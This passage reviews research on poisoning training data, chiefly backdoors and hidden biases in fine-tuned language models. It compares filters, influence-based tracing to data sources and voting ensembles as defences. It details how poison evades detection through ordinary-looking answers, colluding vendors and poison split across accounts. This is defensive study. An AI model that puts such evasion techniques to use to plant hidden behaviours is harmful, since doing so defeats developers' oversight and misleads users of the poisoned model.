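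One defence, DUTI, uses a small trusted dataset to find the examples that most affect the error on trusted data. It did well except on Boston house prices, where it had only eight trusted examples.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that as the poisoned share grows, the fit moves towards the poison until honest examples have larger errors than poisoned ones. A filter that removes the largest errors then removes honest data. Density weights can reverse in the same way. If 40% of the pool lies 2σ from the true mean, the MDPDE with β = 0.5 moves by 1.1σ. The poisoned examples then have a weight of 0.82 and the clean ones an average of 0.67, so a developer who ranked sources by weight would flag the honest ones as poisoned.

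The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older defences. In the experiments, defences that need a rejection rate were set to discard 40% of the data, however much of it was poisoned. When 5% was poisoned, they had to discard clean examples making up at least 35% of the data, which may explain some of the cases where they did worse than no defence. Proda was run with groups of five examples to save time, although every dataset had more than five inputs, so its results are weak evidence about Proda as Wen and colleagues designed it. But TRIM also failed in a simulated example where it was given the exact amount of poison, once that amount passed about 24%.

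### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defence, BayesClean, that needs neither a trusted dataset nor an estimate of the poisoned share. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each prediction a mean and a variance. The variance combines the noise in the data with uncertainty about the model's coefficients. BayesClean accepts examples within 0.5 standard deviations of the predicted mean, flags those between 0.5 and 1.5 for inspection, and rejects the rest. In the experiments, it also rejected the flagged examples.

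Poison that doesn't fit the clean pattern increases the variance, so the accepted band widens as the poisoned share grows. BayesClean is therefore less likely to throw out honest data at the poisoning levels where the older filters start to do so. In the simulated example, it still filtered out the poison when the poisoned share was 30%. On the real datasets, it was competitive with the other defences when there was little poison and better than most of them once the share passed 20% to 30%, including against stealthy attacks. It was also competitive in most cases on the neural networks, where defences still often did more harm than good.

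BayesClean can improve a regression's fit, but it would be a poor test of sources. If errors are normal and the band is symmetric around the prediction, about 62% of honest examples fall outside it. The regression can still fit well because errors in opposite directions roughly cancel. But a rejection is worthless as evidence against any one example, and counting rejections by source doesn't fix this. In the twenty-source case, 25 poisoned examples at 1.41σ would raise the corrupt source's rejection rate by only 0.9 standard errors, less than their effect on its average weight. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also tested BayesClean only against an attack that didn't take it into account.

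### Earlier attacks on outlier filters

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) had already found the same weakness in classifiers. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, they studied how much damage any attacker could do after a filter removed points far from the centre of their class. On two image tasks, telling the digit 1 from 7 and dogs from fish, a filter that used the true class centres kept the error at or below 4% under every attack they tried, even with 30% poison. Their calculated upper bounds on the error under any possible attack were 7% and 10%. But on IMDB film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. They attributed this to the large number of irrelevant word features, which give an attacker many ways to poison the data without being filtered out.

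A real filter has to estimate the centres from poisoned data. With centres estimated this way, 30% poison raised the error on the digits to 40%. Using the MDPDE to estimate the centres robustly might narrow the gap between this filter and one that knows the true centres.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018; journal version 2022), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, then designed attacks to evade five kinds of filter. The filters were based on distance from the class centre, distance along the line between the two centres, training loss, distance from nearest neighbours, and fit to the main directions of variation. Each filter removed 5% of the data, and the attacker added 3%. Errors still rose from 3% to 24% on spam detection and from 12% to 29% on film reviews, whichever filter the defender used. Older attacks that ignored defences all failed against the same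 filters, so success against those attacks is weak evidence that a defence works.

The poisoned points didn't need a high loss under the poisoned model. This matters for density weights because, in simple models, they rank examples in much the same way as the loss. But the loss filter became much more effective when the defender trained the classifier in a way the attacker didn't expect, such as by making a single pass through the data.

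Koh and colleagues doubted that better outlier detectors would solve the problem. They pointed out that even if the defender had a perfect model of clean data, an adversary could skew the dataset's statistics with points that each look realistic. They were more hopeful about bounded losses. If a learner could directly minimise its number of mistakes, 3% poison could add only about 3 percentage points to its training error. By comparison, their attack added 21 points to the test error on spam. The density power divergence gives a bounded loss, but such losses are not convex, and Koh and colleagues warned that an attacker could steer training towards a bad local minimum.

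### What stealth costs the attacker

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues confirm that stealthier poison does less damage to an undefended model, and the example of estimating a normal mean gives an idea of how much less. An attacker needs one corrupt source out of 20, with every example at 10σ, to move an ordinary mean by 0.5σ. Moving the MDPDE that far at β = 0.5 takes five sources, because even perfectly placed poison has to make up about 23% of the pool. That is a serious obstacle for an attacker who has to bribe or break into each vendor separately. It is less serious if the sources share a weakness. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues have in mind networks of sensors from a few suppliers, where an attacker who can compromise one device can compromise many more with almost no extra effort.

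Poison that stays close to normal data does little general damage because every honest example counteracts it. When the attacker targets a narrow behaviour, only the honest examples relevant to that behaviour counteract the poison, and there may be very few. Suppose a pool of 10,000 examples contains 20 honest answers to an obscure question, and 20 wrong answers would be enough to cancel them. If making the wrong answers inconspicuous cuts the effect of each to a quarter, the attacker needs 80, which is still under 1% of the pool. With the same reduction, an attack that needed 2,000 examples would need 8,000. If a backdoor's trigger never occurs in honest data, no honest examples counteract it. Stealth may slow learning, but an attacker who needs a few hundred examples can usually supply several times as many.

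Koh and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2018. Their attacks had to change predictions across the whole data distribution, whereas a targeted attack might need only about 50 poisoned examples to cause an error on one chosen input. *Witches' Brew* (2020) shows that such attacks can be hard to detect. Its attack slightly altered 2,000 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 to make a network misclassify particular images. An outlier filter was tested on a set of images, two in five of which were poisoned. Of the 500 images it removed, 248 were poisoned, compared with the 200 expected from random selection. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) attributes failures like this to an assumption behind common filters that poison lies far from clean data in the inputs or the representation.

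A poisoned example still can't be entirely ordinary. If a clean model would already give the planted response to the trigger, it would learn nothing from the example. Something about the example must therefore be improbable under a clean model, but perhaps only a few tokens in a long answer, or only the pairing of a particular prompt with a response that would be unremarkable elsewhere. A score that averages over the whole answer, or that is computed without the prompt, can miss this completely.

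## Detection tests on language-model fine-tuning data

Some filters catch poisoned fine-tuning text almost perfectly when the poisoned examples share something conspicuous, such as a strange word or a repeated answer, but do little better than chance when the poisoned answers read like ordinary ones. No published test appears to score poisoned fine-tuning text with the minimum density power divergence estimator. The tests below don't group examples by source, but they are the closest evidence on whether the estimator's weights could find a poisoned source in real text.

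### Conspicuous triggers

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) tests two filters on a standard backdoor dataset whose poisoned examples all contain the made-up word "BadMagick". The first filter removes every example containing a word that is unusually frequent in the suspect data compared with a reference dataset. It caught 100% of the poisoned examples with no false alarms. The second, a language-model judge, reads up to 1,000 examples, describes any suspicious theme, and then checks each example against that description. The judge also caught 100%, and it flagged 6% of the other examples, which lacked the trigger but were harmful in other ways. On an entirely clean dataset, the word filter flagged 3.6% of examples and the judge 7.8%.

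Both filters also have an "oracle" version, which is given information a real developer wouldn't have. The oracle word filter compares the suspect data with a clean version of the same dataset, and the oracle judge gets a full description of the attack. Both caught every poisoned example in a dataset that trains a model to adopt Hitler's persona. On a dataset about Israeli dishes, the judge caught every poisoned example but the word filter caught none. In two datasets, the wording of harmless replies carries a coded message. The oracle judge, which was given the codebook, caught all of these replies without flagging any of the 1,035 clean examples mixed into each dataset.

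### Answers that are too similar

*Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector based on the observation that a backdoor usually produces much the same malicious answer every time. The detector takes as input the training examples and a reference model that already does the task reasonably well.

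1. Compare each answer with the reference model's answer to the same prompt, and set aside those that differ a lot.
2. Represent each of these suspicious answers by its word counts, with rare words counting more.
3. Group the answers into clusters, and remove the cluster whose members are unusually close together.

On a question-answering dataset, the detector caught 96% to 98% of the poisoned examples for each of three kinds of trigger, with a false-alarm rate of 0.0%. Attack success rates fell from 88–99% to zero. Results on translation were similar.

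Older detectors did much worse on the same questions. One that looks for out-of-place words caught every poisoned example with a word trigger but also flagged 59% of the clean examples. Another, which translates text into a different language and back, identified 98% of the poisoned examples for one trigger with no false alarms. The attack still succeeded 97% of the time because the method rewrites text but leaves the malicious answers in the dataset.

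Chen and colleagues' detector first searches for outliers, a step that by itself flagged 11% to 14% of the clean examples in one translation dataset. It then looks for excessive similarity, as PRODIGY does with clients' updates. Density weighting has no similarity check, so once a model has learned a repeated answer, every copy is probable and gets a high weight.

Two results matter to anyone who wants to accuse a contributor of poisoning. The detector's hit rate for a word trigger fell to 65% when only 1% of a sample of 10,000 translations was poisoned. On datasets with no poison, it flagged 9.4% of the question-answering examples, and 4.7% and 0.04% of the examples in the two translation datasets. Clean answers can also cluster, for instance when many questions have the same short answer. Chen and colleagues also note that comparing an answer with a reference is hard when the question is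 open-ended, as questions to a chatbot normally are.

### Answers that look ordinary

The main datasets of Draganov and colleagues contain everyday prompts with very short answers, such as "Red, blue, yellow" for the three primary colours. The answers come from a language model with a hidden bias towards one target (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom), but they don't openly mention that target. Models trained on these answers still tend to name the target when asked for their favourite religion, president, leader or country. Attack success, the share of about 50 such questions on which the model names the target, averaged 51% over 32 training runs, compared with 0.25% for models trained on clean answers.

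The table shows the percentage of the poisoned examples that each filter flagged.

| Filter | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word filter | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| Oracle word filter | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Judge | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Oracle judge | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 5.8 |

None of the detection methods flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples. Draganov and colleagues had set the word filter to flag at most 5% of clean calibration data, so it did about as well on the poison as random flagging would. Many of its flags were for code formatting. The ordinary judge flagged a smaller share of the poison than of the clean dataset. The oracle judge flagged answers such as "Vostok77" to a request for a random password and "Tea. Rain." to a request for two examples of a liquid. These may well reflect the hidden preference, but an honest contributor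 could have written either.

Filtering therefore reduced attack success only slightly. Averaged over four models and four targets, attack success was 56% after removing a random 10% of the examples, 52% and 53% after the two word filters, 53% after the judge and 48% after the oracle judge. Having another model rewrite every answer lowered attack success the most, but only to 36%.

Draganov and colleagues also tried filters that work on representations, including the two spectral methods that removed backdoors from image classifiers. The table shows the attack success rate, in per cent, for GPT-4.1 Mini.

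| Filter | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 76 | 65 | 46 |
| Random 10% removed | 66 | 78 | 59 | 36 |
| Spectral Signatures | 72 | 78 | 65 | 36 |
| SPECTRE | 56 | 82 | 57 | 36 |
| Activation Clustering | 56 | 64 | 49 | 30 |
| Isolation Forest | 50 | 68 | 76 | 32 |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34 | 56 | 0 | 36 |

After SPECTRE, attack success ranged from 36% to 82% and averaged 58%, compared with 60% after random removal. After Activation Clustering, which groups examples by their representations, it averaged 50%. The lower rate might be a real improvement, but each figure is based on about 50 questions, so its standard error is around 7 percentage points even before counting differences between training runs.

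The classifier in the last row had an unrealistic advantage because it had trained on real poison for the same four targets, yet it stopped only the Stalin attack. It classified answers as clean or as favouring one of the four targets, and was right 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. That is far too inaccurate for cleaning a dataset but could be enough for judging a source, because a 20-point improvement over guessing across 500 answers would be overwhelming evidence. However, a developer would have to know the target and have examples of the poison.

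Draganov and colleagues tried the attack with 30 public figures. It worked well for Marie Curie and Nelson Mandela but not at all for Pablo Picasso or Al Capone. It also requires a setting where short answers are appropriate. They didn't test reinforcement learning, or objectives such as making a model write worse code. Repeating each run would have cost too much, so they checked statistical significance only across groups of runs. They also didn't formally test whether human reviewers notice patterns that the filters miss, although the examples looked harmless to the researchers themselves.

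### Datasets with no clean majority

These datasets were poisoned throughout, which is a hard setting for robust statistics. SPECTRE looks for a minority of examples whose representations differ from the rest. If every answer is shifted in the same direction, the shift becomes part of the mean, and the filter subtracts it. The tests therefore resemble checking one data source with no others to compare it with. They don't show that the same source would go undetected among 19 clean ones.

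Comparing sources might work better, because small shifts add up in a source's mean even when they barely affect its average weight. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, found something similar in the kind of text that Draganov and colleagues' filters missed. They turn each answer into a vector with a standard text encoder, subtract the average vector of clean models' answers to the same prompt, and average the differences over the whole dataset. They then list the 20 terms in a large vocabulary that are closest to that average.

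When the clean answers came from an unbiased version of the model that wrote the poisoned ones, at least one of the 20 terms was related to the true target for 97% of datasets. The false-alarm rate, for targets that a dataset did not have, was 7%. When the clean answers came from other models, the share of datasets with a related term fell to 57% and the false-alarm rate rose to 11%. The Matthews correlation coefficient (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) fell from 0.83 to 0.46. Performance drops because each model has its own style, and subtracting another model's clean answers does not cancel it out as subtracting its own does. In one comparison, the words closest to a pro-British dataset were "telly", "fella" and "bloke" if GPT-4.1 had written it, and "Leather", "Literary" and "Antiques" if a Gemma model had.

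A developer comparing vendors would usually have the harder task, because honest vendors employ different writers and use different models, and nobody has a clean version of a suspect vendor's answers. The method also identifies a broad topic better than an exact target (it confused Reagan with Stalin), and it can't distinguish praise from criticism. Jürß and Liò tested only fully poisoned datasets with a single bias. If a vendor poisoned a tenth of its answers, the average would move only a tenth as far.

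*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) describes another test for whole datasets, which measures how much more probable each answer becomes when the model is first instructed to hold a suspected bias. The test flags the dataset if the answers as a group become more probable by over three standard errors. It is better at detecting biases that transfer strongly, which are the ones a developer would most want to find. However, the developer has to guess the bias in advance and have a well-calibrated reference model. The false-alarm rate for one test of a clean dataset is a little under 0.5%, so testing 20 honest vendors for 50 possible biases each would produce about four false accusations on average.

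### Poison among crowdsourced examples

Furukawa and Oprea tested filters on mostly clean data, with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 honest ones about mathematics. Each poisoned example was a plain request for a question on some topic, followed by a suitable question. They ran three anomaly detectors on the instructions alone, the responses alone, and both together, and had a language-model judge assess complete examples. Five of these ten tests found no poison. The judge found 4% of the poisoned examples, and fewer than 2% of the examples it flagged were poisoned.

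The best result, an F1 score of 0.378, came from CVDD, a detector that learns what normal text looks like and was applied only to the responses. After duplicates were removed, it flagged 103 responses, of which 38 (37%) were poisoned. It missed another 60 poisoned responses, so it caught 39% of the poison. In other experiments by Furukawa and Oprea, the attack worked with as few as 50 poisoned examples, which let an attacker extract 8.8% of the training questions almost word for word from one model, up from 2.4%. Since CVDD missed more than 50, filtering with it would probably not have stopped the attack.

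Counting CVDD's flags by contributor might still have exposed the attacker. CVDD flagged about 65, or 1.3%, of the honest responses. If one contributor had supplied all 100 poisoned examples along with 400 honest ones, about 44 of that contributor's responses would have been flagged, compared with six or seven for an honest contributor of the same size. Even a filter that is poor at cleaning data can be good at identifying a poisoned source, provided it flags poison more often than clean text. The filters that Draganov and colleagues tested on their own poison did not, so counting their flags by source would not help. Counting also fails if the attacker spreads the poison across many accounts, since 50 accounts with two poisoned examples each would gain less than one extra flag per account.

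Removing duplicates may have hidden a useful sign of poisoning, because the attacker repeatedly asked for questions in nearly the same words. One detector caught 40% of the poisoned instructions with a precision of only 2%, which implies that only five distinct poisoned instructions remained after deduplication and that the detector found two of them. Searching each contributor's data for repeated instructions before deduplication might have revealed the pattern, although honest contributors also reuse templates.

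### Share or number of poisoned examples

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues found that the attack's success depended on the poisoned share of the data. Mixing in clean answers weakened the attack, and 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 with 6,000. The success of the backdoors studied by Souly and colleagues depended instead on the number of poisoned examples. The most likely reason for the difference is that clean answers counteract a general preference, such as one for Britain, but not the response to a rare trigger that they never contain.

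An attacker who wants to shift a model's general preferences has to supply much of the training pool, which is harder when the developer uses many sources. A vendor with a twentieth of the pool would have far less influence than the attacker had in these experiments. Adding trustworthy data and capping each vendor's share also help against this kind of attack, but neither does much against a few hundred examples with a rare trigger.

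Several sources could also together supply the share of poisoned data. Draganov and colleagues mixed poisoned answers from two different models in equal parts, and the trained model named the target 44% of the time for Britain, 22% for Reagan and 44% for Catholicism, compared with 0% for a clean control. Two colluding vendors could therefore promote the same target in different styles, which would make them harder to catch by looking for overly similar sources.

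They also planted a conditional preference, where the model favours Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentions Reagan. Neither the oracle judge nor rewriting the answers stopped it. This is more like a backdoor with a rare trigger, but half of the 50,000 training examples were poisoned, so it isn't evidence that a small number would be enough. The reverse version, with Catholicism as the trigger and Reagan as the target, worked much worse.

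### Detecting poison by its likelihood

A filter based on training loss is closer to the estimator, because it scores examples by how improbable their answers are under a model. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found that as few as 100 poisoned examples could teach a model to treat any text containing a chosen phrase, such as "James Bond", as positive. Many of these examples paired clearly negative text with a positive label, which is improbable under an unpoisoned model. Flagging the examples with the highest loss removed many of the poisoned ones, along with a moderate amount of clean data. For one-word labels, density weights computed from the same model would rank the examples in the same order. But Wan and colleagues considered filtering only a moderate defense, and it reduced the model's accuracy.

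Such a ranking could fail once the model has learned the poison. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) poisoned 2% to 10% of the data, pairing each trigger with one kind of answer, such as the label "negative". The fine-tuned models gave the planted answer for 82% to 100% of new inputs containing the trigger. They probably also assigned high probability to the planted answers in their training data, so weights computed from those models might have placed the poison among the most trustworthy examples. A developer could instead flag the answers with the highest weights, but that would also catch unpoisoned answers that are short and predictable.

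The poisoned data also improved the model's score on a public benchmark in all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario that Wu and colleagues tried. A developer who removed one source at a time and compared benchmark scores would therefore conclude that the poisoned source was valuable.

### Testing the estimator on this kind of data

A fair test of the estimator would need a pool with origin tags and an honest majority, which none of these experiments provides. The honest sources should differ as much as real vendors do, with different writers, topics and typical answer lengths. Otherwise any unusual source will stand out, and the test will be too easy. The poison should include at least a conspicuous trigger, a repeated answer, the plain requests for questions and the ordinary-looking short answers. Each should appear at several doses, both in one source and spread over several.

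The test could compute weights for each token or for whole answers with an adjustment for length, but averaging over an answer can hide a few harmful tokens. Poisoned answers can regain their weight during training, so the test should record weights early and also score each source with a model trained on the others. It should compare several values of β with β = 0, which is ordinary maximum likelihood. If ranking examples by ordinary loss finds the bad source just as often, the estimator does not improve detection. The average embedding of each source's answers would be another useful baseline, since it can reveal a bias that no single answer shows.

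The tests should report results by source rather than by example. Many of the trial pools should contain no poison, because Chen and colleagues' detector raised false alarms mainly on clean data. Showing with 95% confidence that a method wrongly flags a source in fewer than about 5% of clean pools would require roughly 60 clean pools with no false alarms. Repeating this for five groups of sources and four values of β would take 1,200 fine-tuning runs. Draganov and colleagues needed about an hour on one high-end GPU for each run with models of around 12 billion parameters, so a large laboratory could manage the full set, and smaller models would need less compute.

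If the method flags a source in a pool, the developer should retrain without that source and test the model with the trigger. The test should also include an attacker who knows how the weights work and chooses answers to which the model already assigns fairly high probability.

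## Tracing a behaviour back to its source after training

A poisoned example can look ordinary, but it still has to change the model. After a model misbehaves, a developer can use training-data attribution to work out which training examples made the bad answer more probable, then add up their effects by source. In some fine-tuning experiments, this method has found nearly all the planted examples. Its main drawback is that someone usually has to see the behaviour first. A developer who can't wait for that can train a separate model on each source and combine the models' predictions by vote, which limits the influence of any one source.

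### Influence on a behaviour

An influence score measures how much one training example changes one behaviour of the model, such as the probability of a bad answer to a particular prompt. It is different from an estimator's influence function, which describes how the estimate changes.

Under maximum likelihood, a small extra weight ε on example z moves the parameters by ε·H⁻¹·u(z). Here u(z) is the gradient of the example's log-probability, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and H⁻¹·u(z) is the influence function. If B is the behaviour, the influence score is

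∇B · H⁻¹ · u(z)

Setting ε to −1/n approximates the effect of deleting the example from a dataset of n.

Suppose the model is a normal distribution with mean μ and σ = 1, and B is its log-density at some point q. The score of a training example z is then (q − μ)(z − μ). With μ at 0 and q at 3, a poisoned example at 1.41 scores 4.2 and an honest example at −3 scores −9. Density weights would make the honest example look more suspicious, but only the poisoned one pulls the model towards q. An honest example at 1.41 would also score 4.2, so a high score doesn't prove bad intent.

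A language model has too many parameters for H to be inverted exactly, so some methods approximate the inverse. Others, such as TracIn, leave H out and add up products of gradients from several points during training. These shortcuts can measure very different things. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an image classifier simple enough that they could compute the scores accurately. The ranking of examples by their effect over one training step was almost unrelated to the ranking by their effect once the model had fully readjusted.

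### Representation gradient tracing

The same team had earlier proposed representation gradient tracing (RepT), a method that avoids parameter gradients, in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). RepT takes as input the fine-tuned model, its training data, and one prompt with its bad answer.

1. Choose the layer whose representations differ most from those of the layer before, or the last layer if none stands out.
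2. Give each training example a signature made of two vectors from that layer: the representation of the last prompt token, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation at the first answer token.
3. Compute the same signature for the bad prompt and answer.
4. Rank the training examples by the cosine similarity of their signatures to this one.

The first vector summarises the prompt, and the second describes how the representation would have to change for the model to begin that answer.

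The backdoor test used a training set of 5,000 everyday instructions, 5% of which were poisoned by putting "TY" in front of the prompt and changing the sentiment of the answer. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters learned the backdoor almost perfectly. Of the 250 examples that RepT ranked highest, 99.7% to 99.9% were poisoned, compared with 4% to 8% for the gradient-based methods, which is about what random selection would achieve.

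Li and colleagues attribute the other methods' failure to the similarity between the clean and poisoned examples. A parameter gradient also spreads a faint signal over a huge number of weights, and the gradient's size depends heavily on the length of the answer. The other methods did better at finding openly harmful training examples. With LESS, the best of them, harmful examples made up 90% to 98% of the top ten but only 24% to 29% of the top 250. RepT was also faster, taking 22 minutes on a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 20 hours for classical influence functions.

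This backdoor test was easy in one respect: every poisoned prompt contained the trigger and no clean prompt did, so a method could do well just by finding prompts that resemble the reported one. The 2026 paper prevents this by adding harmless examples that contain the trigger in a different context and have correct answers. It scores methods by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and was about 0.1 for a random one. Plain similarity between representations, which resembles the first half of RepT's signature, scored only 0.49 and flagged the harmless trigger examples twice as often as random selection did. The comparison did not include RepT itself.

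TracIn did best, at 0.87, but only when Li and colleagues defined the behaviour as the model's raw score for the wrong answer's token. It scored 0.48 when they used the loss averaged over the whole response, and did no better than chance when they used the loss on the explanation alone. Removing the 10% of examples that the raw-score version ranked highest cut the attack success rate from 81% to about 5%.

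### Instruction tuning, summaries and code

Some detectors use influence scores before anyone reports bad behaviour. In *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function*, Jiawei Li (2026) computes each training example's average influence on a set of test inputs, reverses the meaning of those inputs (by adding "not", for instance), and computes it again. A clean example's influence should change sign, while a poisoned example's should stay strong and unchanged because it comes from the trigger.

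Using a single transformation that reverses meaning, Li flagged 653 examples, of which only 23 were poisoned. Li then combined six transformations on 1,000 examples, of which 3.3% were poisoned. One rule found all the poisoned examples, and 66% of its flags were correct. A stricter rule found 91% of them with no false alarms. These results need some caution because the first rule flags examples whose influence varies most between transformations, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that poison's influence stays the same. In the single-transformation test, Li also chose the 100 test inputs with the most trigger words, but a developer wouldn't know what the trigger words were.

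Results were weaker elsewhere. On mathematics problems, 15 of the 100 most suspicious examples were poisoned, though removing all 100 stopped the planted behaviour. On TinyLlama, where memory limits ruled out the combined method, 5.9% of the flagged examples were poisoned, compared with 5% of the data overall.

Li also tried flagging the examples with the highest loss, which had worked moderately well for Wan and colleagues. None of the 1,000 examples with the highest loss was poisoned, so density weights from the same model would probably have failed too.

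*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) applies influence scores to models that summarise documents. The poison it targets needs no trigger, so its effects appear on ordinary documents. The method selects the 20% of training examples with the largest influence on a clean validation set, then flags those whose summaries reverse the document's sentiment, add toxic language, get facts wrong or show demographic bias. With 10% of the data poisoned, precision was 86% to 96% and recall 84% to 94% across nine models.

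That recall seems to count only the poison that the first step kept, since the top 20% contained just 71% to 86% of all the poison. Multiplying the two figures suggests that the method found 60% to 80% of the total. When the attacker spread the poison evenly across high, medium and low influence levels, the reported recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%. The method also needs both the training data and the model's weights.

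*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, which traces unsafe code completions to training files without using gradients. Given a reported prompt and its unsafe completion, a language model describes the unsafe behaviour. A search then retrieves the 500 training files with the most similar code, and the language model judges whether each file shows the same behaviour.

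Most tests had 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, but it also flagged between 25 and 72 clean ones, so with 20 poisoned files only about 22% to 44% of its flags were correct. That is good enough for cleaning the data, since removing the flagged files cut the attack success rate to 3% or less, but a flag is poor evidence against the author of any single file. Each report cost about $0.33 to investigate.

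### Adding up the blame by source

Most of these methods trace a behaviour only to individual examples. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) also ranks the data owners. It scores each example by how closely its gradient aligns with that of the misclassified input at several points in training. It then averages the scores of each owner's highest-scoring examples, because averaging over all the owner's examples would dilute the effect of a small amount of poison.

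Suppose influence scores for honest examples follow the standard normal distribution, and a source of 50,000 examples contains 25 poisoned ones that each score 5. The poisoned examples raise the source's average by just over half a standard error, which is too little to distinguish from chance. But the source's 25 highest scores average at least 5, compared with about 3.6 for an honest source of the same size. For an honest source of 500 examples, the 25 highest would average only about 2.1, so the developer has to adjust for size or large honest sources will look suspicious.

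Rose and colleagues tested the method on images, malware and film reviews, usually with 10 data owners, of whom one to four were malicious. They report that it still works when the attacker splits the poison among several owners, a tactic that defeats methods that remove one source at a time. The similarity between two gradients at a fixed point in training doesn't depend on whether another owner sent a copy of the same data, so every colluding owner gets a high score.

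The owners in these tests had nearly the same mix of labels, but real vendors would have different mixes. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that two earlier tracing methods did worse on unbalanced data. UTrace averages example scores from one of those methods.

Honest sources can also be part of the cause. Clarke and colleagues use a toy model to explain why some poison works only when mixed with clean examples. In their account, a model learns from the clean examples which feature of the poisoned prompts is the trigger. An accurate influence score could therefore attribute part of the behaviour to an honest vendor's data. A developer should read the highest-scoring examples before accusing a vendor.

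### What tracing requires

If an attacker uses a backdoor with a secret trigger on only a few victims, they may not realise that the model misled them, and the developer may never receive a report. So tracing is better suited to behaviours that ordinary users run into, such as biased summaries or insecure code.

The reports also have to be genuine. A vendor could invent a bad completion that resembles a competitor's data. Rose and colleagues assume this doesn't happen, and suggest cryptographic commitments as a safeguard. Gao and colleagues recommend that a person review reports before the investigation starts.

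Finally, tracing requires records that the developer may no longer have. RepT and CodeTracer need the training examples, which a contract or privacy law may require the developer to delete. UTrace avoids this problem by storing compressed gradients during training, but Gao and colleagues note that large training pipelines typically don't keep gradients. A record of each example's source is just as important. If two vendors sent the same example and the developer removed duplicates, the developer will blame only the vendor whose copy remained, unless the records list both.

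### Voting between separately trained models

Certification doesn't require anyone to see the behaviour or know the trigger. The developer divides the data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and answers every prompt by majority vote. A poisoned part can corrupt only its own model. If the winning answer leads the runner-up by at least

2k + 1

votes, then k corrupt parts cannot have changed the result, because each can take one vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up.

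With 20 sources, the developer can treat each source as a separate part and train one model on it. Suppose 14 models answer "no", five answer "maybe" and one answers "yes". "No" leads by nine votes, so four corrupt sources can't change the result. Five could make "maybe" win by ten votes to nine, and it would take seven to make "yes" win. If only one source is corrupt, a lead of three votes is enough to protect the answer, however many poisoned examples that source contains and however ordinary they look.

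The developer has to divide the pool by source. With a random split, 25 poisoned examples from one source would land in about 14 of the 20 parts. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) explains that the guarantee depends on dividing the potentially poisoned data, of any kind, into independent subsets, so a subset can be a vendor's whole delivery.

However, each model learns from only a twentieth of the data. If only one vendor covers tax law, the other 19 models will outvote the one trained on it. Using fewer parts may not weaken the guarantee. For very wide networks and attackers who only flip labels, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) finds that a few parts can give stronger guarantees than many if each model is itself robust. A robust loss might help make each model robust,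 but the developer would need a proven limit on how many flipped labels each model can withstand.

### Certifying generated text

Text is harder to certify than a single label because every token affects the ones after it. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have the models vote on one token at a time, with every model continuing from the winning text. They certify either that the text cannot change or that an attacker cannot produce a particular harmful text. The second guarantee is often easier to give because forcing a specific output can take more corrupt sources than causing any change.

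The largest experiment split 50,000 examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a model with about a billion parameters on each part to choose software tools. For the median prompt, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a different valid tool. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% without fine-tuning. But running the 500 models one after another on a single GPU raised the response time from 0.3 seconds to 150 seconds. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made this about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

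The figure of 249 is a number of examples, and one vendor can easily send more than that. If 500 examples from a single source were scattered at random over 500 parts, they would land in about 316 parts, more than the certificate allows.

Another experiment used 20 parts of a preference dataset, the same number as in the twenty-source example. When one training example was changed, which could corrupt at most one model, simple voting guaranteed only about the first six tokens of an answer on average. Voting with a run-off raised this to about eight. The guarantee against a particular harmful response covered 20 to 25 tokens.

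Voting can help even where no certificate applies. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, the attack worked up to 49% of the time on a single model but at most 6% on the 20 voting models. Each model presumably saw about a twentieth of the poisoned examples, which may have been too few to install the behaviour. Ghitu and Wicker still list triggered backdoors among the threats their method does not eliminate by itself.

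Models trained on one source each could help to trace a bad source, which a vote alone does not identify. If a user reports a bad answer, the developer can give the same prompt to all 20 models and see which ones give that answer. This requires no gradients. It would identify two colluding sources if each supplied enough poison to install the behaviour by itself, but it would miss poison that works only when mixed with another source's clean examples.
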